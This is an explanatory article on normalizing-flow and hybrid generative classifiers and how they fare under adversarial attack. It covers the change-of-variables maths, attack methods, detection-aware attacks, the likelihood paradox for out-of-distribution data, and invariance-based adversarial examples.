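# Normalizing-flow and hybrid generative-discriminative classifiers under adversarial attack

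## How a normalizing flow becomes a classifier

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that gives an exact probability density for its input. It maps an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, to a latent vector $z$ of the same length, and its inverse maps $z$ back to $x$ without loss. Flows began as generative models, used to produce new images and to estimate how probable an existing image is. Researchers later turned them into classifiers, partly because they hoped a model of the whole input would resist adversarial examples better than a network that learns only to predict labels.

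The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an adversarial example as a test input modified to change the model's prediction to one the attacker chose, while staying similar to the original by some measure of distance. On images, the change is often too small to see. The problem is more than a decade old, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that even its simplest version, resisting small bounded changes, is largely unsolved.

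An ordinary (discriminative) classifier computes $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label $y$ given the input $x$. These probabilities sum to one whatever the input is, so even a picture of random noise receives a label, possibly a confident one. A generative classifier starts from $p(x\mid y)$, the density of the input within each class, and gets the label probabilities from Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}$$

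The class densities contain more information than the probabilities computed from them. Suppose two equally common classes give one input densities of 5 and 5, and another input densities of 0.001 and 0.001. Both inputs get a probability of 50% for each class. The densities still let a generative classifier distinguish an input that fits both classes from one that fits neither, which Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, use as their main illustration of what such a classifier offers.

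$p(x\mid y)$ is hard to compute for an input as large as an image. Variational autoencoders, another family of generative models, optimize only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. A flow computes the likelihood exactly, which is why much of the work on generative classifiers uses flows.

### The density of an input

Take one dimension first. The flow $f$ sends $x$ to $z=f(x)$, and it sends a tiny interval of width $dx$ around $x$ to an interval of width $|f'(x)|\,dx$ around $z$. Both intervals must hold the same probability, so $p(x)\,dx=p(z)\,|f'(x)|\,dx$. In $D$ dimensions the interval becomes a small box, $f$ acts on it almost linearly through its Jacobian $J$ (the $D\times D$ matrix of partial derivatives $\partial z_i/\partial x_j$), and the volume of the box changes by the factor $|\det J|$. Cancelling the volume of the box and taking logarithms gives the change-of-variables formula:

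$$\log p(x)=\log p(z)+\log|\det J|$$

*Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) gives the same volume argument in the opposite direction, from $z$ to $x$. Where $f$ stretches a neighbourhood of $x$, that neighbourhood covers more of the latent space, so the density at $x$ goes up.

The latent density $p(z)$ is usually a standard Gaussian, so $\log p(z)$ is $-\lVert z\rVert^2/2$ plus a constant. Training maximizes $\log p(x)$ over the training images. The Gaussian term favours latent vectors near the origin, and the determinant term stops the network from mapping every image close to the origin. If $f$ consists of $K$ invertible layers, it is also invertible and its log-determinant is the sum of the layers' log-determinants, so it is enough to design one good layer and stack it.

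There is one practical wrinkle. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a continuous density could grow without limit by putting ever narrower spikes on those numbers. Practitioners therefore add uniform noise about as wide as one brightness level. With this correction, as Kingma and Dhariwal (2018), in *Glow*, put it, the training loss measures the expected cost of compressing the data, in nats or bits. Dividing by the number of input values gives the standard yardstick for density models, bits per dimension:

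$$\text{bits per dimension}=-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

Here $p(x)$ is defined with each brightness level one unit wide. Lower scores are better, and a model that treated all 256 levels as equally likely would score 8.

### Why a coupling layer is cheap

A generic network is unsuitable as a normalizing flow because it has no inverse and because the determinant of a generic $D\times D$ matrix takes on the order of $D^3$ operations. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $D=3072$, so each layer needs about 29 billion operations per image. Solving only one of these problems is not enough. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), a primer, gives the example of planar flows, an early design whose determinant is fast to compute but whose inverse generally has no closed formula.

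Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, solved both with the affine coupling layer. The layer splits its input into two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It copies $x_1$ unchanged and uses it to compute a scale and a shift for $x_2$:

$$y_1=x_1,\qquad y_2=x_2\odot e^{s(x_1)}+t(x_1)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element and $s$ and $t$ are neural networks. To invert the layer, read off $x_1=y_1$, compute the same scale and shift again, and undo them:

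$$x_2=\bigl(y_2-t(y_1)\bigr)\odot e^{-s(y_1)}$$

Inverting the layer never requires inverting $s$ or $t$, so both can be arbitrarily deep and complex. For example, with $x=(1,2)$, $s(1)=0.5$ and $t(1)=-1$, the layer outputs $y_2=2e^{0.5}-1\approx2.30$, and the inverse recovers $x_2\approx(2.30+1)e^{-0.5}\approx2$.

The determinant is cheap for a related reason. Since $y_1$ does not depend on $x_2$, the Jacobian is triangular:

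$$J=\begin{bmatrix}I&0\\ \partial y_2/\partial x_1&\operatorname{diag}(e^{s(x_1)})\end{bmatrix}$$

The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so $\log|\det J|$ is the sum of the outputs of $s$, which is 0.5 in the example. The derivatives of $s$ and $t$ are all in the lower-left block, so they don't affect the determinant. They do affect how far a small change in $x_1$ moves $y_2$, which matters to an attacker.

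One coupling layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so Dinh and colleagues alternate which half each layer transforms. Glow, the flow behind most of the classifiers that researchers have attacked, mixes the colour and feature channels between layers with a learned invertible matrix, which generalizes reordering them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Kingma and Dhariwal report 3.35 bits per dimension for Glow and 3.49 for RealNVP, a difference of about 430 bits over the 3072 values in each image.

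Each block of a residual flow computes $x+g(x)$, as in an ordinary residual network. The block is invertible because $g$ has a Lipschitz constant below 1, meaning that $g$ always shrinks the distance between two inputs. Unlike a coupling layer, which has formulas for its inverse and log-determinant, a residual flow computes the inverse by numerical iteration and estimates the log-determinant stochastically.

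### Two ways to add labels

One construction replaces the single latent Gaussian with one Gaussian per class. Class $y$ gets its own mean $\mu_y$ in latent space, and the change-of-variables formula gives

$$p(x\mid y)=\mathcal N\bigl(f(x);\mu_y,I\bigr)\,|\det J|$$

Bayes' rule converts the flow's class-conditional likelihoods into class probabilities, which makes the flow a generative classifier. Kingma and Dhariwal trained a class-conditional Glow with a small classification loss added, but used it to generate images and did not report its accuracy. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, built classifiers this way for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, giving each class its own mean and variance. Mackowiak and colleagues fixed all variances at 1 and applied the method to ImageNet, which has a thousand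 classes of full-size photographs. Learning a thousand separate means in a latent space of 150,528 dimensions would take about 150 million parameters, so the group learned a small part of each mean freely and built the rest from 128 shared prototype vectors, which reduced the number to roughly 19 million.

The other construction is the hybrid model of Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*. It keeps one latent Gaussian for all the data and puts a linear classifier, the head, on top of $z$. The joint density is the product of the two parts:

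$$p(y,x)=p\bigl(y\mid f(x)\bigr)\;p_z\bigl(f(x)\bigr)\;|\det J|$$

A single forward pass yields both the label probabilities and the density. Training minimizes $-\log p(y\mid x)-\lambda\log p(x)$, where the generative weight $\lambda$ sets how much the density counts relative to the labels. The density and the classification head share every parameter of $f$. The latent space has no built-in cluster for each class.

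### A one-dimensional example

Let $f(x)=2x$. Two equally common classes have latent means $-1$ and $+1$, both with unit variance. The Jacobian is the number 2.

An input $x=0.3$ goes to $z=0.6$. The Gaussian around $+1$ has density 0.368 there and the one around $-1$ has 0.111. Multiplying by the Jacobian gives $p(x\mid{+1})=0.737$ and $p(x\mid{-1})=0.222$. The log-odds in favour of $+1$ are

$$\log\frac{0.737}{0.222}=\frac{(0.6+1)^2-(0.6-1)^2}{2}=1.2$$

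and the posterior probability of class $+1$ is $1/(1+e^{-1.2})\approx0.77$. The overall density is the average of the two class densities, about 0.479. Here are the same quantities for two further inputs:

| $x$ | $z$ | Log-odds for $+1$ | $p({+1}\mid x)$ | $p(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.479 |
| −0.05 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.484 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 0.999994 | 0.0000015 |

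Moving $x$ from 0.3 to −0.05 flips the label and slightly raises the density. The two classes overlap so much that the density is highest between them, so a density check would not detect this change. If the means were at −3 and +3, the density halfway between them would be about 45 times lower than at either mean. At $x=3$, the posterior probability of the predicted label is close to 1 even though the density is some 300,000 times lower than at 0.3, so the posterior alone does not show that the input is in a low-density region.

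The Jacobian had no influence on the 0.77. The factor 2 appeared in both class densities and dropped out of their ratio. This holds for any flow. The factor $|\det J|$ depends on $x$ but not on the class, so it multiplies every term in Bayes' rule, above and below the line, and cancels. What remains depends only on the squared distances $\lVert z-\mu_y\rVert^2$. Expanding the square gives

$$-\tfrac12\lVert z-\mu_y\rVert^2=\mu_y^{\top}z-\tfrac12\lVert\mu_y\rVert^2-\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2$$

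The last term is also the same for every class, so it cancels too. The posterior is a softmax (exponentiate the class scores and divide by their sum) over the linear scores

$$\mu_y^{\top}z-\tfrac12\lVert\mu_y\rVert^2+\log p(y)$$

That is the last layer of an ordinary neural network, with $\mu_y$ as the weights. With equal covariances, the flow-based generative classifier and the hybrid model are both linear softmax classifiers on invertible features. If each class has its own variance, the $\lVert z\rVert^2$ terms no longer cancel and the boundary in latent space is curved, but the Jacobian determinant still cancels.

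An attacker can easily compute the gradient of the log-odds between classes $a$ and $b$ with respect to the input, which is $J^{\top}(\mu_a-\mu_b)$, by backpropagating through $f$ as through any other network. In the example, this gradient is $2\times2=4$ everywhere. An attack that aims only to change the label can ignore the density, which matters at test time only if the model uses it to reject inputs.

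During training, however, the likelihood term shapes $f$, which determines how far an input must move before its label changes. Modelling the input could therefore still make a classifier more robust, but because of the cancellation, that robustness would have to come from the features $f$ has learned.

### Attacks on the label

NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including any defence in place. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it and see its outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but NIST justifies using them because they test a system against the worst case.

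A budget limits how far the attacker may move the input. An $L_\infty$ budget caps the change to each pixel value, and the classic choice on colour images is 8/255 of the brightness range. An $L_2$ budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them. Budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable. Changing all 3072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74, some thirteen times the $L_2$ budget of 33/255 (about 0.13) that Fetaya and colleagues use on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they allow an $L_2$ distance of 1.5.

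Projected gradient descent is the workhorse for a fixed budget. It takes a small step that increases the classification loss, moves the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out, and repeats:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\bigl(x_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x_k,y)\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ projects back into the allowed region. In the one-dimensional example, every step from $x=0.3$ goes left. With a budget of 0.25, the attack ends at 0.05 and the label is still correct, but a budget of 0.35 lets it cross the boundary to −0.05, where the label is wrong. Robust accuracy is accuracy on the inputs that such an attack produces. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with making it standard to report robust accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy.

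The Carlini-Wagner attack asks how small a successful change can be. In the form that Mackowiak and colleagues use, it minimizes

$$\lVert x-x_{\text{adv}}\rVert^2+c\,L_{\text{class}}^{(\kappa)}(y_{\text{target}})$$

The class loss pushes the input towards a target class, $c$ balances the two terms, and $\kappa$ sets the margin by which the target's score must exceed the next highest. The natural result to report is a distance, where a larger distance means a more robust model.

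The boundary attack uses only the model's decisions, not its gradients. It starts from an image that the model assigns to a wrong class and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image while keeping the wrong label. It is usually slower than a gradient attack, but it is valuable for checking a gradient attack's results.

The reason is gradient masking, in which a defence makes its gradients useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Even the toy classifier can do this. At $x=0.3$ the cross-entropy loss has a gradient of size 0.93. At $x=3$ the boundary is only ten times further away, but the posterior is so close to one that the gradient is 0.000025. Once the log-odds get somewhat past a hundred, single-precision arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero and projected gradient descent stops moving. Log-odds that sum over thousands of latent coordinates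 can get that large. Attacking the difference between the class scores, as the Carlini-Wagner loss does, avoids this problem because the gradient of that difference is 4 everywhere in the toy classifier. For ordinary adversarial examples, Rando and colleagues say the evaluator only has to check that the input gradient is smooth and that following it leads to adversarial examples. If a boundary attack succeeds where a gradient attack fails, the gradients probably caused the failure.

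### Attacks on the detector

The simplest way to use the density is to reject any input whose density is below a threshold $\tau$. Nalisnick and colleagues propose setting $\tau$ to the lowest density of any training example, minus some slack. When their model rejects an input, it outputs $p(y)$ instead, for instance equal probabilities for all classes.

A detection rate means little without the share of clean inputs that the threshold rejects, which can be large. Fetaya and colleagues set their threshold at 1.4 bits per dimension on MNIST, where every clean test image passes, and at 4 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, where only 78.6% pass.

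One-sided thresholds also miss inputs whose density is too high. A standard Gaussian in 3072 dimensions is densest at its centre but almost never produces a sample there, because its samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$. A typicality test therefore uses two cut-offs and rejects inputs whose density falls outside them. In the single-input version that Mackowiak and colleagues describe, the cut-offs lie symmetrically around the mean log-likelihood of the training data. Their ImageNet likelihoods were skewed, so they also tried cutting off equal shares of the training data at both ends, which made little difference.

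To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers vary the threshold across its full range and plot the share of attacked inputs caught against the share of clean inputs wrongly rejected. The area under this curve, the ROC-AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 100% means perfect separation, 50% is no better than guessing, and below 50% the attacked inputs tend to look more normal than the clean ones. ROC-AUC is less informative for security work because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Mackowiak and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a practical false-alarm rate, and a detector with a respectable ROC-AUC can still catch very few attacks at that rate.

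Once a model rejects inputs, a fair attacker has to get past the rejection as well. A detection-aware attack aims for a wrong label and an acceptable likelihood at once. For the Carlini-Wagner attack this takes one more term in the loss. Fetaya and colleagues use

$$\max\{0,\,-\log p(x_{\text{adv}})-T\}$$

which is zero while the input passes the threshold $T$ and grows as its likelihood falls short. A flow makes this convenient, since its log-likelihood is exact and differentiable. Against a two-sided test the attacker would have to keep the likelihood inside a band.

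The boundary attack needs a different change. Fetaya and colleagues add an extra class, "non-image", for everything the detector rejects, and then run the attack towards a real class. The detector rejects all the random images the attack would usually start from, so it starts from a real image of the target class instead. They also report both how often each attack fools the classifier and how often it does so undetected. Reporting only the lower rate would hide how much of the defence depends on the detector's threshold.

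### What counts as a sound evaluation

Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts over 50 defences from leading machine-learning venues that adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence, later broke. According to NIST, most mitigations have no proof of security and are used because they appear to work in practice.

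The common standard in 2026 is AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists AutoAttack's four main parts. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, one of which uses a loss based on differences between class scores. The third looks for a minimal change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* reports that when AutoAttack's creators, Croce and Hein, ran it on published defences, the measured robustness of many dropped significantly.

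Running a standard attack tool is not enough to establish robustness. The checklist that *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* takes from Carlini and colleagues includes adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks, and evidence that the attacks have converged. The attack code can also be at fault. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) trace false confidence to mismatched models, unverified implementations and uneven computing budgets. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under equal conditions.

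For flows, the adaptive part of the checklist matters most. AutoAttack tries to change the predicted label, and none of its four attacks includes a likelihood term. It can therefore test the softmax on $z$, but if a model's claimed robustness relies on a rejection rule, the evaluation also needs detection-aware attacks, with and without gradients, at a threshold that rejects a known share of clean images. Most of the flow classifiers in the literature date from 2018 to 2020 and were tested with a Carlini-Wagner attack, a boundary attack or something weaker.

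## The argument that modelling the input protects a classifier

Modelling the input could protect a flow classifier only through the features the flow learns or through a rule that rejects unlikely inputs. In 2018 there were respectable arguments for both.

### The case for optimism

A discriminative network can keep only the features that separate the training classes and discard the rest. If fur texture is enough to tell cats from buses, the network doesn't need to detect legs or wheels, and an attacker only has to alter the texture. A density model has to account for the whole image. Fetaya and colleagues, who ended up criticizing this argument, state it most clearly. They say that a conditional generative model cannot discard any information in the input, so it may be harder to fool. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model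 on MNIST*, illustrate the idea with a cat. A model that has learned that cats have pointed ears and four legs can test whether such features could have produced a given input.

A separate argument, the "off-manifold" conjecture, holds that the natural images of a class occupy a thin surface (a manifold) in the space of all images, and that adversarial examples lie far from it. Suppose an attacker alters a cat picture until the classifier outputs "dog". In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) argue that either the picture is truly ambiguous or a perfect generative model would give it a far lower density as a dog than it gives real dog pictures.

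Fetaya and colleagues describe and reject a version of this argument based on volume. A discriminative classifier can make confident mistakes over vast regions, as long as natural images rarely fall there. A generative classifier's mistakes go undetected only where it assigns high density, and those regions must be small because a density integrates to one. Few natural images should therefore lie close to such a region. This last step fails in high dimensions, where a small region can have a huge neighbourhood. For example, increasing the radius of a 3072-dimensional ball by 1% multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion.

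Finally, a model that knows the density can decline to answer. Li and colleagues propose three rejection rules:

- Marginal detection rejects an input if $p(x)$ is low.
- Logit detection rejects it if $p(x,y)$ is low for the predicted label $y$.
- Divergence detection rejects it if the output probabilities differ too much from the average for that class in training.

Divergence detection works with any classifier, but the two likelihood rules require a generative one. These rules add almost no computation because classification already computes the densities. The classifier and detector also share one model of the data, whereas a separate density model may have learned quite different features from the classifier it protects.

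### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A classifier *resists* an attack if its label stays correct. It *detects* an attack if the label is wrong but its rejection rule flags the input. It *detects out-of-distribution inputs* if the rule flags inputs that differ from its training data but weren't optimized to fool it, such as a house number shown to a model of animals and vehicles.

Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at another. A classifier with very stable labels may still label an image of a house number as a frog, and a detector that catches every house number may still accept an image that an attacker has tuned to its threshold. The argument about discarded information supports only resistance, and the rejection rules provide only detection. The off-manifold conjecture, if true, would help with both, which is probably why people so often treat the claims as one.

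### The deep Bayes experiments

The early evidence came from variational autoencoders rather than flows. Schott and colleagues trained one autoencoder per MNIST digit and reported state-of-the-art robustness in three norms. Many of the successful attacks produced images that looked halfway between two digits.

Li and colleagues called their classifiers "deep Bayes". They built four generative variants and three discriminative ones from similar components. They also added a Bayesian neural network, which randomly drops units at test time to estimate uncertainty. In GBZ, the most robust variant, one latent vector generates both the image and the label.

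They wanted to test natural images as well as digits, but the two generative variants whose CIFAR-10 accuracy they report classified less than 50% of clean images correctly. So they reduced the problem to two classes, airplanes and frogs. The generative classifiers then reached 89% to 92% accuracy on clean images, against 97% for the Bayesian network. They attacked only the 1,577 test images that every model classified correctly, so the attack results don't reflect this difference in clean accuracy.

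The table shows accuracy under two white-box $L_\infty$ attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and a variant with momentum (MIM). The attacks can change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range on MNIST and up to 0.1 on the two-class problem. The 0.1 limit is about three times the usual 8/255.

| Model | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, MIM | Plane/frog, PGD | Plane/frog, MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
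| GBZ (generative) | 32.5% | 5.6% | 67.4% | 40.4% |
| GBY (generative) | 9.0% | 1.5% | 25.7% | 14.6% |
| DBX (discriminative) | 6.0% | 19.7% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Bayesian network | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The generative classifiers have a large lead on images of planes and frogs, but their MNIST results are less reassuring. Adding momentum to PGD, a small change to the optimizer, lowers GBZ's accuracy from 32.5% to 5.6%, below that of one of the discriminative models. This drop suggests that PGD without momentum had not come close to the worst case.

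Li and colleagues checked for gradient masking by transferring attacks from substitute networks and by running SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's class scores. Both were less effective than following the exact gradient, so the group judged masking unlikely. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it shows only that the exact gradients were of some use to an attacker. An attack with a better-chosen loss could still have done much more.

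With thresholds that rejected 5% of clean training images, logit detection caught 91.5% of the successful PGD attacks on GBZ on MNIST, but only 17.0% on images of planes and frogs. These attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

The group also tried a detection-aware attack, which puts an adjustable weight on evading the detector. Against GBZ on MNIST, with a budget of 0.2 and a weight of zero, 64.5% of attacks produced a wrong label, and logit detection caught 90.7% of those. At a weight of 1, only 28.8% produced a wrong label, but the detector caught 22.4% of those. Calculated from these figures, the share of attacks that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection rose from about 6% to about 22%, although Li and colleagues concluded that the attacker could not break classifier and detector together. On planes and frogs, at a budget of 0.1, the share was about 38% for GBZ and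 70% for GBY. The group suspected that the attack had found a "hole", a spot near the real images where the model's density is wrongly high.

To cover all ten CIFAR-10 classes again, they trained deep Bayes on features from VGG16, an ordinary discriminative network. This fusion model reached roughly 90% clean accuracy and withstood their attacks much better than VGG16 alone. They were careful not to claim robustness to all possible attacks.

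### The attack on deep Bayes

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, including deep Bayes. They used code and models from Li and colleagues to attack GBZ on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3 and the fusion model on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

For each class $k$, the model samples ten latent vectors $\eta$, decodes each into an image $\hat x$ and a label $\hat y$, and computes the score

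$$-\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2-L_{\text{CE}}(\hat y,k)+\log p(\eta)-\log q(\eta\mid x,k)$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy between the decoded label and class $k$, and $q$ is the distribution from which the model drew $\eta$. It then averages the exponentiated scores and takes the logarithm to get the class score.

More PGD steps didn't strengthen the attack, but random perturbations with thousands of restarts brought MNIST accuracy below 50%. This worked because the model's sampling caused it to misclassify even an unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the model got it wrong.

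Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms across classes and found that only $L_{\text{CE}}$ mattered, because the others were nearly the same for every class. They ran standard PGD on that term alone, averaging over 100 latent samples to get a steadier gradient. Accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets. Divergence detection, the best-performing detector, caught only 20% of the attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

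To beat the detector as well, they picked a clean image from another class and altered the input until its VGG features matched that image's. This succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. On MNIST their attacks worked with 90% probability, and with 100% once they fixed the random seed.

The finding about $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the strongest evidence against the argument about discarded information. The model represented the whole image, but the terms that measured how well it fit the image hardly differed between classes, so they nearly cancelled when classes were compared, much as the Jacobian determinant does in a flow. The label therefore depended on a small label decoder, and an attacker only had to fool that decoder.

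The rest transfers less directly to flows. The CIFAR-10 attack exploited VGG16, which maps different images to nearly the same features. A flow is invertible, so two different images never share a latent vector, and an attacker can match an image's latent vector exactly only by reproducing that image. But the attacker needs only suitable class scores and an acceptable likelihood, not an exact match. Tramèr and colleagues also did not test the two likelihood rules on MNIST, and they say they do not claim that the techniques they broke lack merit.

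### Higher likelihood for the wrong dataset

The rejection argument depends on a flow giving unfamiliar images a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, before proposing their hybrid model. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and evaluated it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images 2.389. Lower values mean higher likelihood, so the average SVHN image had a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher than the average CIFAR-10 test image. Under a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, small pictures of clothing, the clothing images averaged 2.958 and MNIST digits 1.833. Constant images had the lowest value under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589.

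A one-sided threshold is useless in this situation. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) measured a ROC-AUC of 5.5% for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, far worse than guessing. A Glow trained on SVHN, however, separates CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. The effect also occurs in models without coupling layers. Nalisnick and colleagues saw it in autoencoders and autoregressive models, and *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2021) reports it for continuous flows.

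Part of the explanation is statistical. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less, so Nalisnick and colleagues say it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Under a standard Gaussian, data centred at zero with variance $s^2$ per dimension has an average log-density of $-Ds^2/2$ plus a constant, so data with less variance always has a higher average log-density. A second-order approximation gives the same result for a simplified Glow whose determinant is the same for every input, whatever its parameters. Consistent with this, reducing an image's contrast raises its likelihood.

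Kirichenko and colleagues looked at what the coupling layers learn. The layer $y_2=x_2\odot e^{s}+t$ can be rewritten as

$$y_2=e^{s}\odot(x_2-m),\qquad m=-e^{-s}\odot t$$

where $m$ acts as a prediction of $x_2$ from $x_1$. The log-determinant rewards a large $s$, but a large $s$ magnifies the prediction error, and the Gaussian penalizes large outputs. If a layer fed straight into the Gaussian and its typical error were $\rho$, each value would contribute $s-\tfrac12e^{2s}\rho^2$ to the log-likelihood. The best choice is $e^s=1/\rho$, which gives $-\log\rho-\tfrac12$. Halving the error is worth one bit per value. On this simplified account, the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 means that the flow predicts house-number pixels with about half the error.

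A flow can assign high likelihood to images unlike its training data because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in almost any photograph, whatever it shows, and house numbers have large patches of a single colour. When Kirichenko and colleagues made each layer predict one half of an image from the other, so that neighbouring pixels no longer helped, early layers encoded one half of the image in the other half and later layers decoded it. A flow trained on clothing reconstructed digits this way.

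Flows have the capacity to separate the datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues successfully trained one to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, but it then gave celebrity faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. Narrowing the networks inside the coupling layers let the flow distinguish clothing from digits, but not faces from house numbers. Training the flow on features from a pretrained classifier instead of pixels raised the ROC-AUC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN to 73%. This is a big improvement, but the method reintroduces the kind of discriminative network that Tramèr and colleagues exploited.

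*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why such a flow never generates house numbers even though it gives them high density. Probability is density times volume, and the high-density region is so thin that it contains almost no probability. The paper improves detection by combining the likelihood with an estimate of the region's local dimension. Other corrections compare two models' likelihoods or adjust for how well the image compresses. The raw likelihood remains unreliable, and *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes generative models as worse at this task than dedicated discriminative ones.

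### What this means for detecting attacks

Flows may still be able to detect adversarial examples. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added faint Gaussian noise to images of house numbers and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, the ROC-AUC approached 100%. The coupling-layer calculation suggests that this happens because the flow magnifies deviations by $1/\rho$ where pixels are easy to predict, so even a little noise greatly lowers the likelihood. A flow could therefore detect an adversarial perturbation that resembles noise, even though it fails to detect clean house numbers as out-of-distribution.

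The same magnification is a reason to expect less resistance to attack. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the determinant term rewards sensitivity to the input, whereas many regularization methods penalize it. An attacker who knows about the detector can also look for smooth changes, or lower an image's contrast to raise its likelihood.

To be accurate, a classifier only needs the *ratio* of its class densities to change towards the decision boundary. Fetaya and colleagues still saw hope in the argument that the class-conditional likelihood itself has to fall there, so the classifier might reject images pushed across from another class even if it accepts images of house numbers. But with ten classes, a log-density gap of about 12 between the right class and each of the others already gives the right class a probability of 99.99%, and the log-densities of ordinary images vary by far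 more than that.

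## The argument that invertible networks expose what classifiers ignore

An invertible network keeps all the information in its input, but a classifier on top of it can still base its label on a small part of the latent vector and ignore the rest. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) used invertible networks to examine the ignored part, and found that changing it could turn one object into another without changing the classifier's output. They concluded that classifiers fail through too much invariance as well as too much sensitivity, and proposed a new loss function to address this.

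### Two kinds of adversarial example

Let $D(x)$ be the classifier's label and $o(x)$ the label an oracle would give, in practice a person. A perturbation-based adversarial example $x^*$, the familiar kind, changes the classifier's label but not the person's:

$$D(x^*)\neq D(x),\qquad o(x^*)=o(x)$$

An invariance-based adversarial example changes the person's label but not the classifier's:

$$D(x^*)=D(x),\qquad o(x^*)\neq o(x)$$

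Jacobsen and colleagues also allow a stricter version, in which a whole layer of the network must give the same output for both images. They mostly use the logits, the class scores that go into the softmax.

If the size of the change is unlimited, the same image can be both a perturbation-based and an invariance-based adversarial example. An image that looks like a dog but that the classifier classifies as a goose is perturbation-based if the attacker started from a dog and invariance-based if the attacker started from a goose. The starting point matters because the two searches find different faults.

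*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a toy problem. Points lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on. It uses the point's length, calculated from only 490 of the 500 coordinates. The ten missing coordinates account for about 2% of the squared length on average, so the calculated lengths cluster near 0.99 and 1.29, and a cut-off between them is almost always right.

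An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and lengthen its hidden coordinates until it lies on the outer one. The classifier still gives the same answer, which is now wrong. On the outer sphere, the attacker can instead shift length from the visible coordinates into the hidden ones, which changes the classifier's answer even though the point stays on its sphere. Neither attack works on the other sphere, so perturbation-based attacks alone would not reveal any vulnerability on the inner sphere.

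### The fully invertible RevNet

It is hard to tell what an ordinary network ignores because its pooling and ReLU units discard information at many layers. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this with the fully invertible RevNet, which combines an earlier invertible classifier, the iRevNet, with components from Glow. They removed the iRevNet's final linear layer, so the output $z$ has as many entries as the input. With $C$ classes, $C$ entries of $z$ serve directly as the logits $z_s$. The remaining entries are the nuisance variables $z_n$, which the classification does not use. On ImageNet, the 1,000 logits leave 149,528 nuisance variables.

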